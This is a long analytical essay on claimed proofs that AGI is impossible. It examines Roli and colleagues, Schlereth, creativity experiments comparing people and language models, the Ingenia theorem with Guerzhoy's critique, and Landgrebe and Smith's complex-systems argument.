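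Roli and colleagues argue that even the robot's control program only draws deductions from its inputs, so its outputs depend entirely on what it receives, whereas an organism's actions also come from its own history and organisation. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *thoughts on paper how organisms come to know the world* replies that a language model has a history of this kind in its weights, which training has shaped, and in the text of the current conversation. The commenter is right that two models can answer the same question differently because their pasts differ, but this doesn't answer the part of the argument about life. In *Artificial intelligence is algorithmic mimicry*, Jaeger bases the difference on the fact that living things, unlike language models, continually make and repair themselves and can therefore set their own goals.

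It is unclear why an agent should need to choose its own goals in order to improvise. A worker told to open a can of paint can find the same use for a screwdriver as someone who wants to paint her own fence. An agent that had to run its whole life without instructions would need to choose its own goals, but most tasks people do at work begin with a goal set by someone else. An architect's client, for example, supplies the first goal, and the architect works out the smaller ones.

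Mathematics is a harder test for the theory. Roli and colleagues use it as an example of discovery that no algorithm can fully capture. They quote Andrew Wiles, who described proving Fermat's last theorem as stumbling through one dark room after another until he found each light switch. If OpenAI's solution to a case of the Navier–Stokes problem holds up, and the model produced most of it, then a program has done some of the work that was supposed to require insight, even if it did so by searching through combinations.

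Roli and colleagues consider another objection, which they call quite serious. It may be impossible to tell by observation whether a system has real agency or is a sophisticated algorithm imitating it. They answer that their account explains more about living things, including how they maintain and repair themselves. That may be a good reason for a biologist to accept their account, but only performance matters for AGI, and their answer gives no reason to think that the imitation would do any task worse.

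They also compare their result to Kurt Gödel's theorem that no consistent formal system of ordinary arithmetic can prove every truth about numbers. They observe that arithmetic is still usable and that the truths it misses are rare in practice. Similarly, they say that someone can always extend a formal model to cover a new behaviour, although the process never ends. A machine that kept extending its model as it learned would never finish, but people never finish either.

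### Schlereth's infinite choice barrier

Max Schlereth makes a related claim in more mathematical language. He argues that for any program and any size of error, there is a problem where the program's answer is worse than the best one by at least that much. He calls this the infinite choice barrier and concludes that AGI is impossible.

Schlereth's proof relies on Rice's theorem, which states that no program can correctly determine, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. He applies this to the property of always being close to the best answer. But a program can have a property even if no general method can check every program for it. For example, no general method can identify every program that always prints 7, yet such a program can be written in a single line. Even if the theorem did rule out a program that is always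 close to the best answer, that would show only that every program sometimes does badly. Schlereth allows that people may also be wrong when they decide such questions.

He also argues that a program can't leave its frame, meaning its fixed set of symbols and rules, so a program that knew only Newton's physics could never arrive at the idea that time is relative. But, like the alphabet, a small fixed set of symbols can express ideas nobody has had yet.

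His third argument concerns extreme outcomes, which may have no average. Suppose the chance that a disaster costs more than x million dollars is 1/x, for every x of at least 1. Costs between $1 million and $2 million add about $0.69 million to the average, as do costs between $2 million and $4 million. Every further doubling adds the same amount, so the average is infinite. An agent that ranks its options by average cost cannot choose between two risks of this kind.

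Schlereth concludes that prediction and learning become impossible in such cases. In this example, though, half of all disasters cost less than $2 million and 90% cost less than $10 million, and an agent can learn both facts from experience. An insurer that limits each payment to $1 billion will pay about $7.9 million per disaster on average. Prediction and learning are still difficult, especially when the extreme cases are too rare to appear in the records, but they are equally difficult for a human insurer.

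### Unusual uses for a brick

Psychologists have long tested people's ability to find new uses for objects. In the Alternate Uses Task, a person gets the name of an everyday object, such as a brick, and suggests as many creative uses for it as she can. Human judges rate how original the ideas are, or a program measures how far each use is in meaning from the object. Many researchers have now given the same task to language models.

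*Are Semantic Networks Associated with Idea Originality in Artificial Creativity?* (2026) lists some studies in which people did better than models and others in which models did better, and attributes the conflicting results mainly to differences in method.

The way a test is run can make a large difference to how people compare with chatbots. In 2023 Mika Koivisto and Simone Grassini asked 256 people and three chatbots to think of new uses for a rope, a box, a pencil and a candle. Each chatbot took the test 11 times. The chatbots' ideas were more original on average, but the best human ideas equalled or surpassed theirs. People had only 30 seconds per object, including typing. Carolus, Koch and Feng (2025), in *Time-on-task and instructions help humans to keep up with AI*, repeated the test with 100 new people. Half worked under the original conditions. The other half had two minutes per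 object and were told that the number of ideas mattered as well as the quality. The chatbots still did better on average, but with the extra time and new instructions there was no significant difference between the best human ideas and the chatbots' best. The chatbots included GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now very old.

*Evaluation of Large Language Models as Tools, Models, and Partners*, a review of this research, describes a comparison between GPT-4 and 151 people on three creativity tasks, including this one. GPT-4 scored higher on every measure, even after the researchers cut its answers to match the number each person gave. According to the review, these tasks are older than the models, so the models may have seen the tests and typical answers in training. The review treats the measured advantage as an upper limit until somebody repeats the comparison with material the models can't have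 seen.

This is a strong objection to using the scores as evidence against Roli and colleagues. Psychologists have been collecting uses for bricks for decades, and a model that repeats a forgotten answer may seem original to a judge who has never seen that answer. People also remember uses they have seen, so the test can't separate remembering from inventing in either people or models, and the objection doesn't show that people are more inventive. No one in these experiments has to carry out an idea, so a use can also score well without working.

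A more recent preprint, *Good human thinking populates AI's semantic blind spots* (Moon, Johnson and colleagues, 2026), which has not been peer reviewed, compared the range of ideas instead of the average score. It used 481 sets of human answers about bricks and knives and an equal number from GPT-5-mini. The researchers represented each set as a point in a space where similar meanings lie close together. An answer scored highly if it was far from the dense clusters of common ideas or fell between them. Most uses for a brick involve building something or weighing something down. Crushing the brick to make a dye is far from both, and stacking bricks for a game of "extreme Jenga" falls in between.

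The human answers scored about 1.3 points higher on average, on a scale combining two measures that each have a standard deviation of one point. Human answers of kinds the model rarely gave were about as original as the others, so the extra variety didn't consist of bad ideas. Moon and colleagues then compared 240 people's answers about bricks with answers from 66 different language models and found a slightly larger gap of about 1.5 points. This time, judges rated the human ideas least like the models' as somewhat more original than the rest. People who worked with GPT-4 on uses for a fork also produced a narrower range of ideas than people who worked alone.

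This is probably because people have led different lives, while language models have learned from much the same text and gone through similar training. Moon and colleagues cite evidence that newer models' answers are becoming more alike, so better models may not solve this by themselves. A company that replaced 240 inventors with 240 copies of a model, or even with 66 different models, would probably miss some good ideas. But this compares groups, and one person also misses most of what 240 people would think of. A machine could match any one of those people without matching the variety of the whole group.

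A fairer test of improvisation would give the machine objects and goals it has never encountered, and require it to make its idea work. Unfamiliar game environments, where an AI agent has to discover the rules and the goal by acting, are closer to such a test than any task of listing uses for a brick.

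## The Ingenia theorem: a claimed proof that human-like AI cannot feasibly be learned from data

Roli and colleagues think that no algorithm can improvise as living things do. By contrast, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, accept that human thinking may be a form of computation, in which case some algorithm would behave as people do. But they claim to prove that nobody can feasibly find such an algorithm by learning from data.

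They dispute the belief that AGI is inevitable and close. In their view, any AI that engineers build in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to be anything like a human mind, or even to have one broad human ability such as language or reasoning. In their proof, they remove most of the mess from the engineer's data and still conclude that she will fail.

### Dr. Ingenia's task

The proof is about an imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants to build a human-like AI. She can collect as many examples as she likes of what people do in different situations, and the examples contain no errors, irrelevant details or sampling bias. She can use any learning method, including methods nobody has invented yet. Her data is much better than that of real engineers, who mostly have text from the internet without its context.

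Van Rooij and colleagues call the formal version of her task AI-by-Learning. It represents situations and behaviours as strings of 0s and 1s. The engineer receives a number K and a way of drawing examples from a distribution D, which determines how likely each pair of situation and behaviour is. Her learning method must find a program of at most K bits for an algorithm A. With a probability of at least δ(n), the algorithm it finds must satisfy

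Pr<sub>s∼D<sub>n</sub></sub>[A(s) ∈ B<sub>s</sub>] ≥ |B<sub>s</sub>| / |B| + ε(n)

The symbols have these meanings:

- s is a situation drawn from D, and n is the largest number of bits needed to describe one. D<sub>n</sub> is D for situations of that size.
- A(s) is what the algorithm does in situation s.
- B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B<sub>s</sub> contains the ones that people might display in s. The fraction |B<sub>s</sub>| / |B| is therefore the chance that a behaviour picked at random would be human-like.
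- ε(n) is how much better than chance the algorithm must be.
- δ(n) is how often the learning method must find an algorithm that good.
- K is the space available for storing the program.

The engineer can choose ε(n) and δ(n), as long as neither shrinks faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n. She could choose 1/n or 1/n<sup>3</sup>, for example, but not 1/2<sup>n</sup>.

This requirement is very weak. Suppose situations take 1,000 bits to describe, and people might display 32 of the 1,024 possible behaviours in each one. An algorithm that acted at random would do something human-like 3.1% of the time. If ε(n) and δ(n) are both 1/n, the engineer's algorithm has to do so only 3.2% of the time, and her method may fail to find such an algorithm in 999 out of 1,000 attempts.

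Van Rooij and colleagues deliberately made the task easy, because if even that is infeasible, so is a good imitation of people. They also let the engineer assume that every program she considers runs fast, so any difficulty must come from finding the right program. They rule out only programming languages too weak to express even simple neural networks or logical circuits.

### Perfect or no better than chance

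The proof is by contradiction, and it uses a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance that has no special connection with people. The solver receives examples, each of which pairs a string of n bits with a label, 0 or 1. She also has a promise that one of two things is true:

- some fast program of at most k bits always gives the right label; or
- no program of at most k bits, however slow, is right with a probability above 1/2 + 1/2<sup>n<sup>1−c</sup></sup>, where c is a constant between 0 and 1.

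If c is 1/2 and n is 10,000, the second limit is 1/2 + 1/2<sup>100</sup>, which is practically a coin toss. The solver must decide which of the two limits holds.

This can be hard even though the two cases are very different. Suppose, for example, that a good cipher with a secret 100-bit key produces the labels. Anyone with the key can write a short program that predicts every label, but to anyone else the labels look like coin tosses. To tell them apart from real coin tosses, the solver needs to find the key. Two hundred labels would almost certainly be enough to rule out every wrong key, but there are as many possible keys as there were 100-bit programs for AIXItl to run, so trying them one by one could take the same 40,000 years.

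Shuichi Hirahara, a computer scientist, proved in 2022 that Perfect-vs-Chance is intractable in general. Van Rooij and colleagues use his result as follows:

1. Suppose that some fast learning method M solves AI-by-Learning.
2. Take any case of Perfect-vs-Chance. Treat its strings as situations and its two labels as behaviours, and set K equal to k. A random guess is now right half the time.
3. Give the examples to M, which returns a program.
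4. Test that program on new examples and count how often it is right.
5. Repeat this many times and keep the most accurate program.
6. If that program is clearly better than a coin toss, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise, answer that no program beats chance.

If a perfect program exists, each run of M has some chance of finding a program that beats a coin toss, so repeating the runs makes at least one success almost certain. For example, if each run succeeds 1% of the time, the chance that 500 runs all fail is less than 1%. If no program beats chance, M can't find one. The procedure therefore nearly always gives the right answer, and it is fast if M is fast. But by Hirahara's result, no fast procedure can do this, so M can't exist. Van Rooij and colleagues call this conclusion the Ingenia theorem.

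### Why AI seems to work anyway

Modern AI systems often seem human-like, which looks like evidence against the theorem. Van Rooij and colleagues reply that engineers built these systems with fast methods, or with slow methods stopped early. By the theorem, such methods can't solve AI-by-Learning, so the systems must make many large errors that people have not noticed yet. They call the systems "decoys". In their view, researchers mistake a better score on some test for a good score, and anyone who finds an AI very human-like has not tested it critically enough.

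They cite studies in which AI systems looked human-like until researchers tested them more rigorously, and one in which sudden new abilities turned out to depend on the researchers' choice of measure. These studies date from 2022 and 2023, so they tested old systems.

They also rule out building a mind in parts. If engineers could feasibly build each ability separately and combine them, they could feasibly build the whole, which would contradict the theorem.

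The warning about careless tests is reasonable, but careless testing could not hide a failure as large as the one the theorem implies. If the theorem applied to human behaviour, AI systems would do hardly better than chance in complex situations. When the behaviour is writing a sentence, the probability of succeeding by chance is extremely low. There are about 4 × 10<sup>28</sup> strings of 20 letters and spaces, so even if a trillion of them were acceptable answers to a question, a random string would be acceptable less than once in 10<sup>16</sup> attempts. Chatbots answer ordinary questions acceptably far more often than that.

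Van Rooij and colleagues could reply that these questions are too simple. They say that the task may be solvable when n is small, but that the computing resources it needs become astronomical as n grows. The theorem doesn't specify how large n must be, so no finite set of tests could strictly refute it. For the same reason, it doesn't show whether the situations people actually face are complex enough to make the task infeasible.

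They add that even a much better AI would be wrong in exponentially many situations. This could be true of an excellent system. There are about 10<sup>30</sup> situations that can be described with 100 bits, so an AI that failed in only one in a million would still fail in about 10<sup>24</sup>.

### One distribution or every distribution

In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024), Michael Guerzhoy, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, points out a more basic problem: the letter D has two meanings in the argument. D is the distribution of human behaviour when van Rooij and colleagues introduce the engineer's task, but in the proof it can be any distribution from which a computer can quickly draw examples.

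The difference matters in the third step of the proof, which gives M the data from Perfect-vs-Chance. The engineer needs a method that works on human behaviour, but her task doesn't require it to work on arbitrary strings and labels. A method could fail on some of those and still work on human behaviour.

Guerzhoy shows the flaw in the proof by applying it to ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, instead of human behaviour. The task is to name what each photograph shows, and researchers trained a neural network to do it in 2012. But if the situations are photographs and the behaviours are names, every step of the proof stays the same, so the proof implies that learning this task is intractable.

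Guerzhoy concedes a remote possibility that the network succeeded on ImageNet by luck and that the task is intractable, but he also gives a simpler example. Suppose a program has to learn to tell whether the average brightness of an image is above or below 128, on a scale from 0 to 255. It can add up the brightness of all the pixels and look for the total that separates the two groups. This is certainly tractable, yet the same proof would imply that it is intractable.

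Van Rooij and colleagues could defend the proof by taking the formal definition literally. The definition in their appendix, which Guerzhoy quotes, requires a method that learns "regardless of the distribution". The proof can hold under that requirement, but AI-by-Learning is then a misleading name, because the task is to learn anything that a fast program could do. Leslie Valiant's 1984 work had already led computer scientists to accept that no method can do this.

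Van Rooij and colleagues also claim that their result is a lower bound on the difficulty of the real task, because they gave the engineer ideal conditions. Guerzhoy answers that conditions such as perfect data make her task easier, but that having to cope with every distribution may add far more difficulty than those conditions remove.

### A coat on a hot day

The same gap between all problems and the problems people care about appears in the No Free Lunch theorems, which state that all learning methods perform equally well on average across all possible problems.

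Suppose a learner sees whether someone wears a coat in cold weather and in mild weather, and has to guess whether the person wears one in hot weather. There are eight possible patterns across the three kinds of weather. A copier guesses that the person does the same in hot weather as in mild weather, and a contrarian guesses the opposite.

| Cold | Mild | Hot | Copier's guess | Contrarian's guess |
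|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coat | Coat | Coat | Right | Wrong |
| Coat | Coat | No coat | Wrong | Right |
| Coat | No coat | Coat | Wrong | Right |
| Coat | No coat | No coat | Right | Wrong |
| No coat | Coat | Coat | Right | Wrong |
| No coat | Coat | No coat | Wrong | Right |
| No coat | No coat | Coat | Wrong | Right |
| No coat | No coat | No coat | Right | Wrong |

Each learner is right four times out of eight, as any other learner would be, because the two patterns that fit what the learner has seen always differ in hot weather.

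But hardly anyone goes without a coat in the cold and then puts one on when it gets warmer. That leaves four patterns: always a coat, a coat unless it is hot, a coat only when it is cold, and never a coat. If these four are equally likely, the copier is right three times out of four and the contrarian once. No method can beat the copier here, because someone who wears a coat in both cold and mild weather might or might not wear one in hot weather.

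The copier's tendency to carry on as before is a useful inductive bias. The type of network that first did well on ImageNet has a different one, which is to search every part of an image for the same small patterns, such as edges. This helps with photographs, because a cat looks much the same in the left corner as in the right, but it wouldn't help with a cipher.

The Ingenia theorem differs from the No Free Lunch theorems in two ways. In the coat example, the first two answers contain no information about the third if all eight patterns are equally likely, so a faster computer wouldn't help. In the cipher example, the data do identify the right program, but finding it takes too long. The No Free Lunch theorems also average over all patterns, including ones that no short program could produce. Under the Ingenia theorem, learning is hard even when a short, perfect program exists. The theorem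 therefore shows that assuming the world follows some simple rule is not enough for a learner. AIXI makes this kind of assumption and avoids the difficulty only by having unlimited computing power.

Neither result shows whether human behaviour is among the hard cases, because the No Free Lunch theorems give absurd patterns as much weight as sensible ones and the Ingenia theorem requires success in the worst case.

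### Obstacles to repairing the proof

Could someone prove that human behaviour itself is intractable to learn? Guerzhoy doesn't rule this out, but he describes three obstacles.

**Nobody has defined human behaviour mathematically.** Van Rooij and colleagues describe D only informally, and nobody can prove a theorem about an undefined distribution. Guerzhoy argues that human behaviour is highly structured, in reply to the possible objection that it varies so much that almost any distribution could describe part of it. For example, people who play chess mostly follow the rules, and people who write mostly produce grammatical sentences. Requiring that a computer can draw examples quickly doesn't exclude distributions that lack all this structure.

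**The parts of human behaviour that are hard to learn may not be interesting ones.** People can follow algorithms whose results are very hard to predict. For example, someone could encrypt a message by hand, and no learner could predict the result without the key. But another person couldn't either, so a machine doesn't need this ability to match people. If the data includes the key and the intermediate steps, the learner's task becomes much easier. Guerzhoy adds that people may only ever carry out algorithms that are already known, or nearly so. If the training data includes programs for these algorithms, the machine doesn't have to discover them from their results.

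**A learning method may have the right inductive bias.** A method that favors suitable programs could find a human-like one even if a blind search would be hopeless. Guerzhoy says we may never find such a method for AGI, but nobody has proved that we can't.

Strictly speaking, learning a single fixed distribution can't be intractable if a suitable program exists, so a theorem about intractability can't apply to one distribution alone. If one algorithm produces human behaviour, as van Rooij and colleagues assume, then a very fast "learning method" could print that algorithm without using the data. Nobody knows how to write this method, but it exists, just as there is a short program that prints the correct answer to the Riemann hypothesis.

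A repaired theorem would therefore have to cover a family of distributions, such as all the ways people might behave, given what the engineer knows. The family would include ciphers and every other hard case if she knew nothing, but it would be much smaller if she knew a lot about language, physics and human needs, and it might then contain no hard cases. Guerzhoy makes a similar point about logical puzzles, which are NP-hard in general but easy if each condition involves only two statements.

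### What remains proved

Without the claim about people, the theorem is roughly that no single fast learning method can do noticeably better than chance on every distribution that a computer can sample quickly, even when a short, fast program would be perfect. Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, describes the result in similar terms and adds that it relies on standard but unproven assumptions, including that P ≠ NP and that fast methods can't solve every problem in NP even if they use random choices.

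Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have proved that learning human behaviour is tractable. Nobody has, and he agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved AGI to be inevitable either. Van Rooij and colleagues argue that anyone who calls AGI inevitable must have a feasible procedure that is certain to find it. This is a fair demand if "inevitable" means certain. An engineer who expects AGI because of recent progress is making a weaker claim, which she can support with evidence instead of a proof.

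The theorem also covers only learning from examples of the behaviour to be learned. A program that plays games against itself, or has a computer check its proofs, gets information that isn't in a sample of what people do. It might still fail to become generally intelligent, but the theorem doesn't imply that it will.

Guerzhoy's reply has appeared in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that published the original paper. Van Rooij and Guest have not changed their position. In June 2026 they published *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence*, which warns psychologists against using AI in place of human thinking. In Radboud University's announcement, *Psychologists shouldn't replace thinking with AI*, van Rooij says that nobody can ever train AI systems well enough to reach human-level cognition, and that technology companies won't get close even with astronomical resources.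 This sounds stronger than the 2024 paper, which mostly discussed what engineers could build in the next few decades. The announcement doesn't mention Guerzhoy's objection.

### Children and evolution

The theorem doesn't directly rule out people, because no engineer built them from samples of human behaviour. But children learn much of their behaviour from other people, within a few years and from limited examples. If a child's brain is a kind of computer, as van Rooij and colleagues allow, it already runs a feasible method for learning human behaviour. That method would probably fail on ciphers, but children don't have to learn those.

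A defender of the theorem can reply that evolution has given children strong inductive biases, and that children can ask questions and try things out instead of just watching. This is true, so children's success doesn't show that engineers will find equally good biases. But it does suggest that such biases exist, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that no feasible method could ever learn human behaviour.

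Guerzhoy makes a related argument about evolution. The Earth is a physical system, and it produced beings with human-level language. If P ≠ NP makes producing such beings intractable, then either P = NP or something exponentially unlikely happened here. Such an event is logically possible, and only planets where it happened would have anyone to discuss it. But Guerzhoy thinks it would be more reasonable to doubt P ≠ NP than to believe that the event happened.

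His argument works against the claim that no physical process can feasibly produce human-level minds. It is less effective against the narrower claim about learning from examples, because evolution did not produce minds by copying a given set of behaviours. Evolution also took billions of years and a whole planet, so it gives engineers little idea of how long they will need.

De Haan, Wareham and van Rooij have also applied complexity theory to their own field, cognitive science. With Patricia Rich, they studied one of its central problems, which is working out what process could have produced a system's observed behaviour. Van Rooij and colleagues cite this work when they argue that cognitive science can't go any faster than it does, but they still expect careful theorists to make progress in small steps. If people can slowly learn to explain minds although the general problem is intractable,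 engineers may be able to make progress on building them too.

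## Landgrebe and Smith: the claim that complex systems cannot be modelled well enough

Van Rooij and colleagues accept that some program might behave as people do, but deny that anyone can feasibly find it by learning from data. Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue more broadly that no method will ever give engineers a good enough model of human intelligence, because intelligence belongs to a kind of system that mathematics cannot describe well.

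Landgrebe and Smith, in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), argue roughly as follows:

1. AGI requires technology at least as intelligent as people.
2. The only way to build such technology is to emulate the human brain and nervous system in software.
3. To emulate a system in software, engineers need a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour.
4. Nobody can build such a model of a complex system.
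5. The human brain and nervous system form a complex system.
6. So AGI is impossible.

Landgrebe and Smith (2025) kept this argument in the book's second edition. In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) defend it against two replies. One is that neural networks or computers can in principle reproduce whatever a brain does. The other is that rising test scores show AI becoming more general.

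Landgrebe and Smith say in their book that engineers will never match even the general intelligence of a crow, however fast computers become. Their argument doesn't depend on people having souls, since they believe that the mind is physical and obeys the laws of physics.

### Seven marks of a complex system

Landgrebe and Smith contrast complex systems with "logic systems", whose behaviour people can capture in explicit equations. The philosopher Jonathan Simon (2023), in *Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)*, lists the book's seven marks of a complex system:

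- It evolves, so its boundaries shift and its elements come and go.
- Its elements have different roles, which affect how they interact and which may change over time.
- Several of the basic physical forces act in it at once.
- It is non-ergodic, which roughly means that averages over its possible states don't predict the path it will take.
- It is driven, because a supply of energy keeps it from settling into equilibrium.
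- It depends on context, so the line between the system and its environment keeps moving.
- It is chaotic.

The 2026 paper gives a similar list of six, which leaves out chaos. A hospital ward has several of these marks. Patients arrive and leave, a nurse can take over a colleague's job, and a new disease can change what the whole ward does.

The marks make complex systems difficult to model, but they don't make every model too poor to use. Weather forecasters, for example, make useful predictions about a system that is both driven and chaotic. Jonathan Simon grants that approximation gets harder as a system becomes more chaotic and changeable, but he doubts that good enough approximations are always impossible. He points to NASA's recent successes, such as the DART mission, which steered a spacecraft into an asteroid even though exact solutions are intractable for as few as three bodies attracting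 one another by gravity.

The argument may also depend too heavily on how the book defines "complex". The philosopher and computer scientist William Rapaport (2024), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, notes that the book describes complex systems as ones that people cannot model well enough to give reliable predictions for technology. If "complex" means that, step 4 is true almost by definition, but step 5 becomes much harder to establish. Showing that the brain is complicated, driven and changeable would not be enough. Landgrebe and Smith would have to show that nobody can model it well enough, which is the point in dispute.

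### A gamble that most players lose

The 2026 paper relies mainly on non-ergodicity. In an ergodic system, following one case for long enough gives the same average as looking at every possible case at once. For example, if one person rolls a fair die 6,000 times, her average will be close to 3.5, and so will the average of 6,000 people who each roll once.

The exact definition uses a rule T that moves the system from each moment to the next without changing the overall probabilities of its states. The system is ergodic if every set of states that T leaves unchanged has a probability of either 0 or 1, so the system can't get stuck in one part of its range. The mathematician George Birkhoff proved in 1931 that, for almost every starting state x and any suitable measurement f,

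lim<sub>n→∞</sub> (1/n) Σ<sub>k=0</sub><sup>n−1</sup> f(T<sup>k</sup>x) = E[f]

The left side is the average of f along one path, and the right side is its average over all possible states. A process is non-ergodic for a given measurement if the average along one path never converges, or converges to a value other than the average over all states.

Landgrebe and Smith illustrate this with a gamble described by the physicist Ole Peters. Each round multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. The average multiplier is (1.5 + 0.6) / 2 = 1.05, so the average wealth of a very large group grows by 5% a round. But a typical player wins about half the rounds, and a win and a loss together multiply his wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. He therefore loses 10% every two rounds, or about 5% a round.

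If everyone starts with $100, the two averages soon move far apart:

| Rounds played | Average wealth | Median player's wealth |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $110.25 | $90 |
| 10 | $162.89 | $59.05 |
| 100 | $13,150 | $0.52 |

After 100 rounds, only about 14% of players have more than they started with. A few enormous fortunes keep the average high. A financial adviser who recommended this gamble because of its average return would ruin most of her clients.

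### From non-ergodicity to the failure of machine learning

A learning method usually adjusts a model f to make its average error on n training examples as small as possible:

R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(x<sub>i</sub>), y<sub>i</sub>)

Here x<sub>i</sub> is an input, y<sub>i</sub> is the correct output, and ℓ measures how wrong the model is. Engineers care about the error on future cases, and R̂ estimates that error well if there are enough examples drawn from the same distribution as the future cases.

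Landgrebe and Smith argue that a non-ergodic process breaks this condition. The data the model receives in use will differ from its training data, so a low training error does not guarantee accurate results. They add that human intelligence and its environment are both non-ergodic, and conclude that nobody can ever collect an adequate sample of intelligent behaviour.

Landgrebe and Smith are right that distribution shift removes the guarantee, but a process can be non-ergodic without any shift. In their gamble, the two multipliers have the same probabilities in every round. A program could estimate those probabilities from a few thousand rounds and predict both the growing average and the typical player's ruin.

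Learning can also work when each case follows a different path. Suppose a bag holds equal numbers of two kinds of coin, one that lands heads 90% of the time and one that lands tails 90% of the time. Someone draws a coin and tosses it forever. The average over all the coins is 50% heads, but each coin settles at either 90% or 10%, so the process is non-ergodic. After ten tosses, a learner will almost certainly know which kind of coin it has, and can then guess later tosses correctly nine times out of ten.

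Ergodicity doesn't prevent distribution shift either. A cycle of seasons that repeats exactly every year is ergodic, but a model trained only on summer data will do badly in winter. Collecting data all year solves this problem.

Landgrebe and Smith partly anticipate this. They warn that the gamble is a simple example and that real complex systems lack its regularity, by which they mean recurring patterns. Their argument then depends on the lack of patterns rather than on non-ergodicity. But human behaviour is full of recurring patterns. People sleep at night, answer when someone greets them, and mostly put their words in a grammatical order. A nurse's training is useful because some of what happens on a hospital ward recurs.

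The other problem is that a method without a guarantee can still work. The weather is one of the complex systems Landgrebe and Smith have in mind, yet ECMWF's machine-learned model beats the centre's physical model on most measures. Distribution shift does make neural networks less reliable on record-breaking extremes, but people have to measure the harm in each case rather than deduce from a definition that the method will fail.

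### What kind of impossibility is this?

Landgrebe and Smith distinguish three senses of "impossible". Something is technically impossible if nobody can do it with today's technology, physically impossible if it would break a law of physics, and mathematically impossible if mathematics alone rules out a solution. They mostly use the third sense and give the halting problem as an example of it.

Rapaport objects that there is a proof that no program can solve the halting problem, which assumes that one can and derives a contradiction. Landgrebe and Smith give no such proof about complex systems. They go through the known ways of modelling these systems and argue that each one fails. If all their arguments are correct, no known method works, but this leaves open whether somebody will find a better one.

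Landgrebe and Smith answer that a better method would require a discovery more far-reaching than the calculus, and that great physicists such as Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg thought it would never come. In the University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will “never” rule the world* (2022), Smith says of such a revolution, "We are not holding our breath." But this answer appeals to authority and to the current state of mathematics. Rapaport points out that our hunter-gatherer ancestors could not have imagined the calculus either. The AI researcher Walid Saba (2022), in a review also called *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, finds much of the argument convincing but similarly objects that "never" is a very long time.

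Landgrebe and Smith compare AGI to a perpetual motion machine. The law of conservation of energy rules out a whole class of such machines, including the ones nobody has thought of. Landgrebe and Smith have no comparable law about models, so the comparison isn't fair.

The 2026 paper seems to weaken its claim somewhat, although its abstract still calls AGI "mathematically impossible". In the discussion of simulation, Landgrebe and Smith claim that the equations and starting data for a complex system are unobtainable "in practice". They say they don't claim that the system's behaviour is uncomputable once its equations are known. Something unobtainable in practice may remain so for centuries, or only until somebody invents a better instrument.

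### What a network can represent

One reply to the book is that neural networks can represent practically anything. George Cybenko, and separately Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White, proved universal approximation theorems in 1989. In the form Landgrebe and Smith give, such a theorem is about a simple network

g(x) = C σ(Ax + b)

The network multiplies the input x by a table of numbers A, adds b, applies a fixed function σ to each result, and combines the results using another table C. Suppose σ is continuous and not a polynomial. Then for any continuous function f on a closed and bounded set of inputs, and any permitted error, some network of this form stays within that error of f everywhere on the set. For example, some network can match a graph of one day's temperature in Leeds to within a hundredth of a degree.

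Landgrebe and Smith give three reasons why this doesn't refute them. The theorem shows that a suitable network exists, but not that training on limited data will find it. It covers a fixed function on a bounded range, whereas natural systems keep entering conditions outside that range. It also assumes a stable function to approximate, and they doubt that intelligent behaviour has one.

The first two reasons are correct. A network that matches today's temperatures may be useless for tomorrow's, and the theorem alone is not enough to infer that AGI is coming.

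The third is less convincing. A person may greet the same colleague warmly on Monday and coldly on Tuesday, so no stable function leads from "sees colleague" to "greets warmly". But if the input also includes the fact that they argued on Monday afternoon, the same rule could explain both greetings. In AIXI's environments, too, what happens next can depend on the whole history. Changing behaviour therefore doesn't show that no stable rule exists, though the rule might be far too complicated for anyone to learn.

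### Simulating a brain

Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* (2023), by a reader of that blog, makes a more ambitious reply to the book, based on the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle. The physicist David Deutsch proposed in 1985 that a universal quantum computer could perfectly simulate any finite physical system. A brain is such a system, so if the principle is true, a computer could in principle simulate one, and the simulation would presumably be as intelligent as the original.

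Landgrebe and Smith answer that the principle is a conjecture, not a theorem. They add that using it would require the equations for a particular brain, the exact starting state of about 10<sup>26</sup> particles, and everything the brain exchanges with its surroundings. They also argue that a perfect simulation of one brain would reproduce only one path of a non-ergodic system, which wouldn't help anyone forecast an open environment.

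The second answer is a strong challenge to the idea that AGI will come from copying a brain. Recording one byte for each particle in the brain would fill 100 trillion one-terabyte drives, and a full quantum description would take vastly more. A simulation might not need that much detail, but simpler brains have also been difficult to model. *Your Book Review* gives the example of a millimetre-long roundworm with only 302 neurons. Biologists had mapped all the connections between them, but as of 2023 nobody could model the worm's behaviour.

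The third answer misses the point, because a brain doesn't forecast everything in an open environment either. If engineers somehow simulated a nurse's brain perfectly and connected the simulation to suitable senses and a body, it would only need to do what her brain does, not predict the future of the ward. Her brain also follows just one path through life, and she is still intelligent.

Jonathan Simon adds that engineers may be able to build something else with human-level intelligence even if nobody can copy a particular brain. A person who wants to live forever inside a computer may need a copy of her own brain, but AGI doesn't require one.

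### Does AGI need a model of a brain at all?

Step 2 of the argument is that emulating the brain is the only route to AGI. Rapaport thinks this mistakes the goal. He distinguishes emulating a person, which means following the same internal steps, from simulating her, which only requires getting the same results. A pocket calculator gets the same answer to a multiplication as a person with a pencil, without copying what her brain does. He says simulation is enough for most AI researchers. He compares the book's argument to saying that the only way to reach the moon is by ladder and that no ladder is long enough.

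The book's own definition of AGI supports him. Landgrebe and Smith count a machine as AGI if its intelligence at least equals a person's, or if it copes with the problems in people's surroundings about as adequately as people do, a condition that makes no reference to brains.

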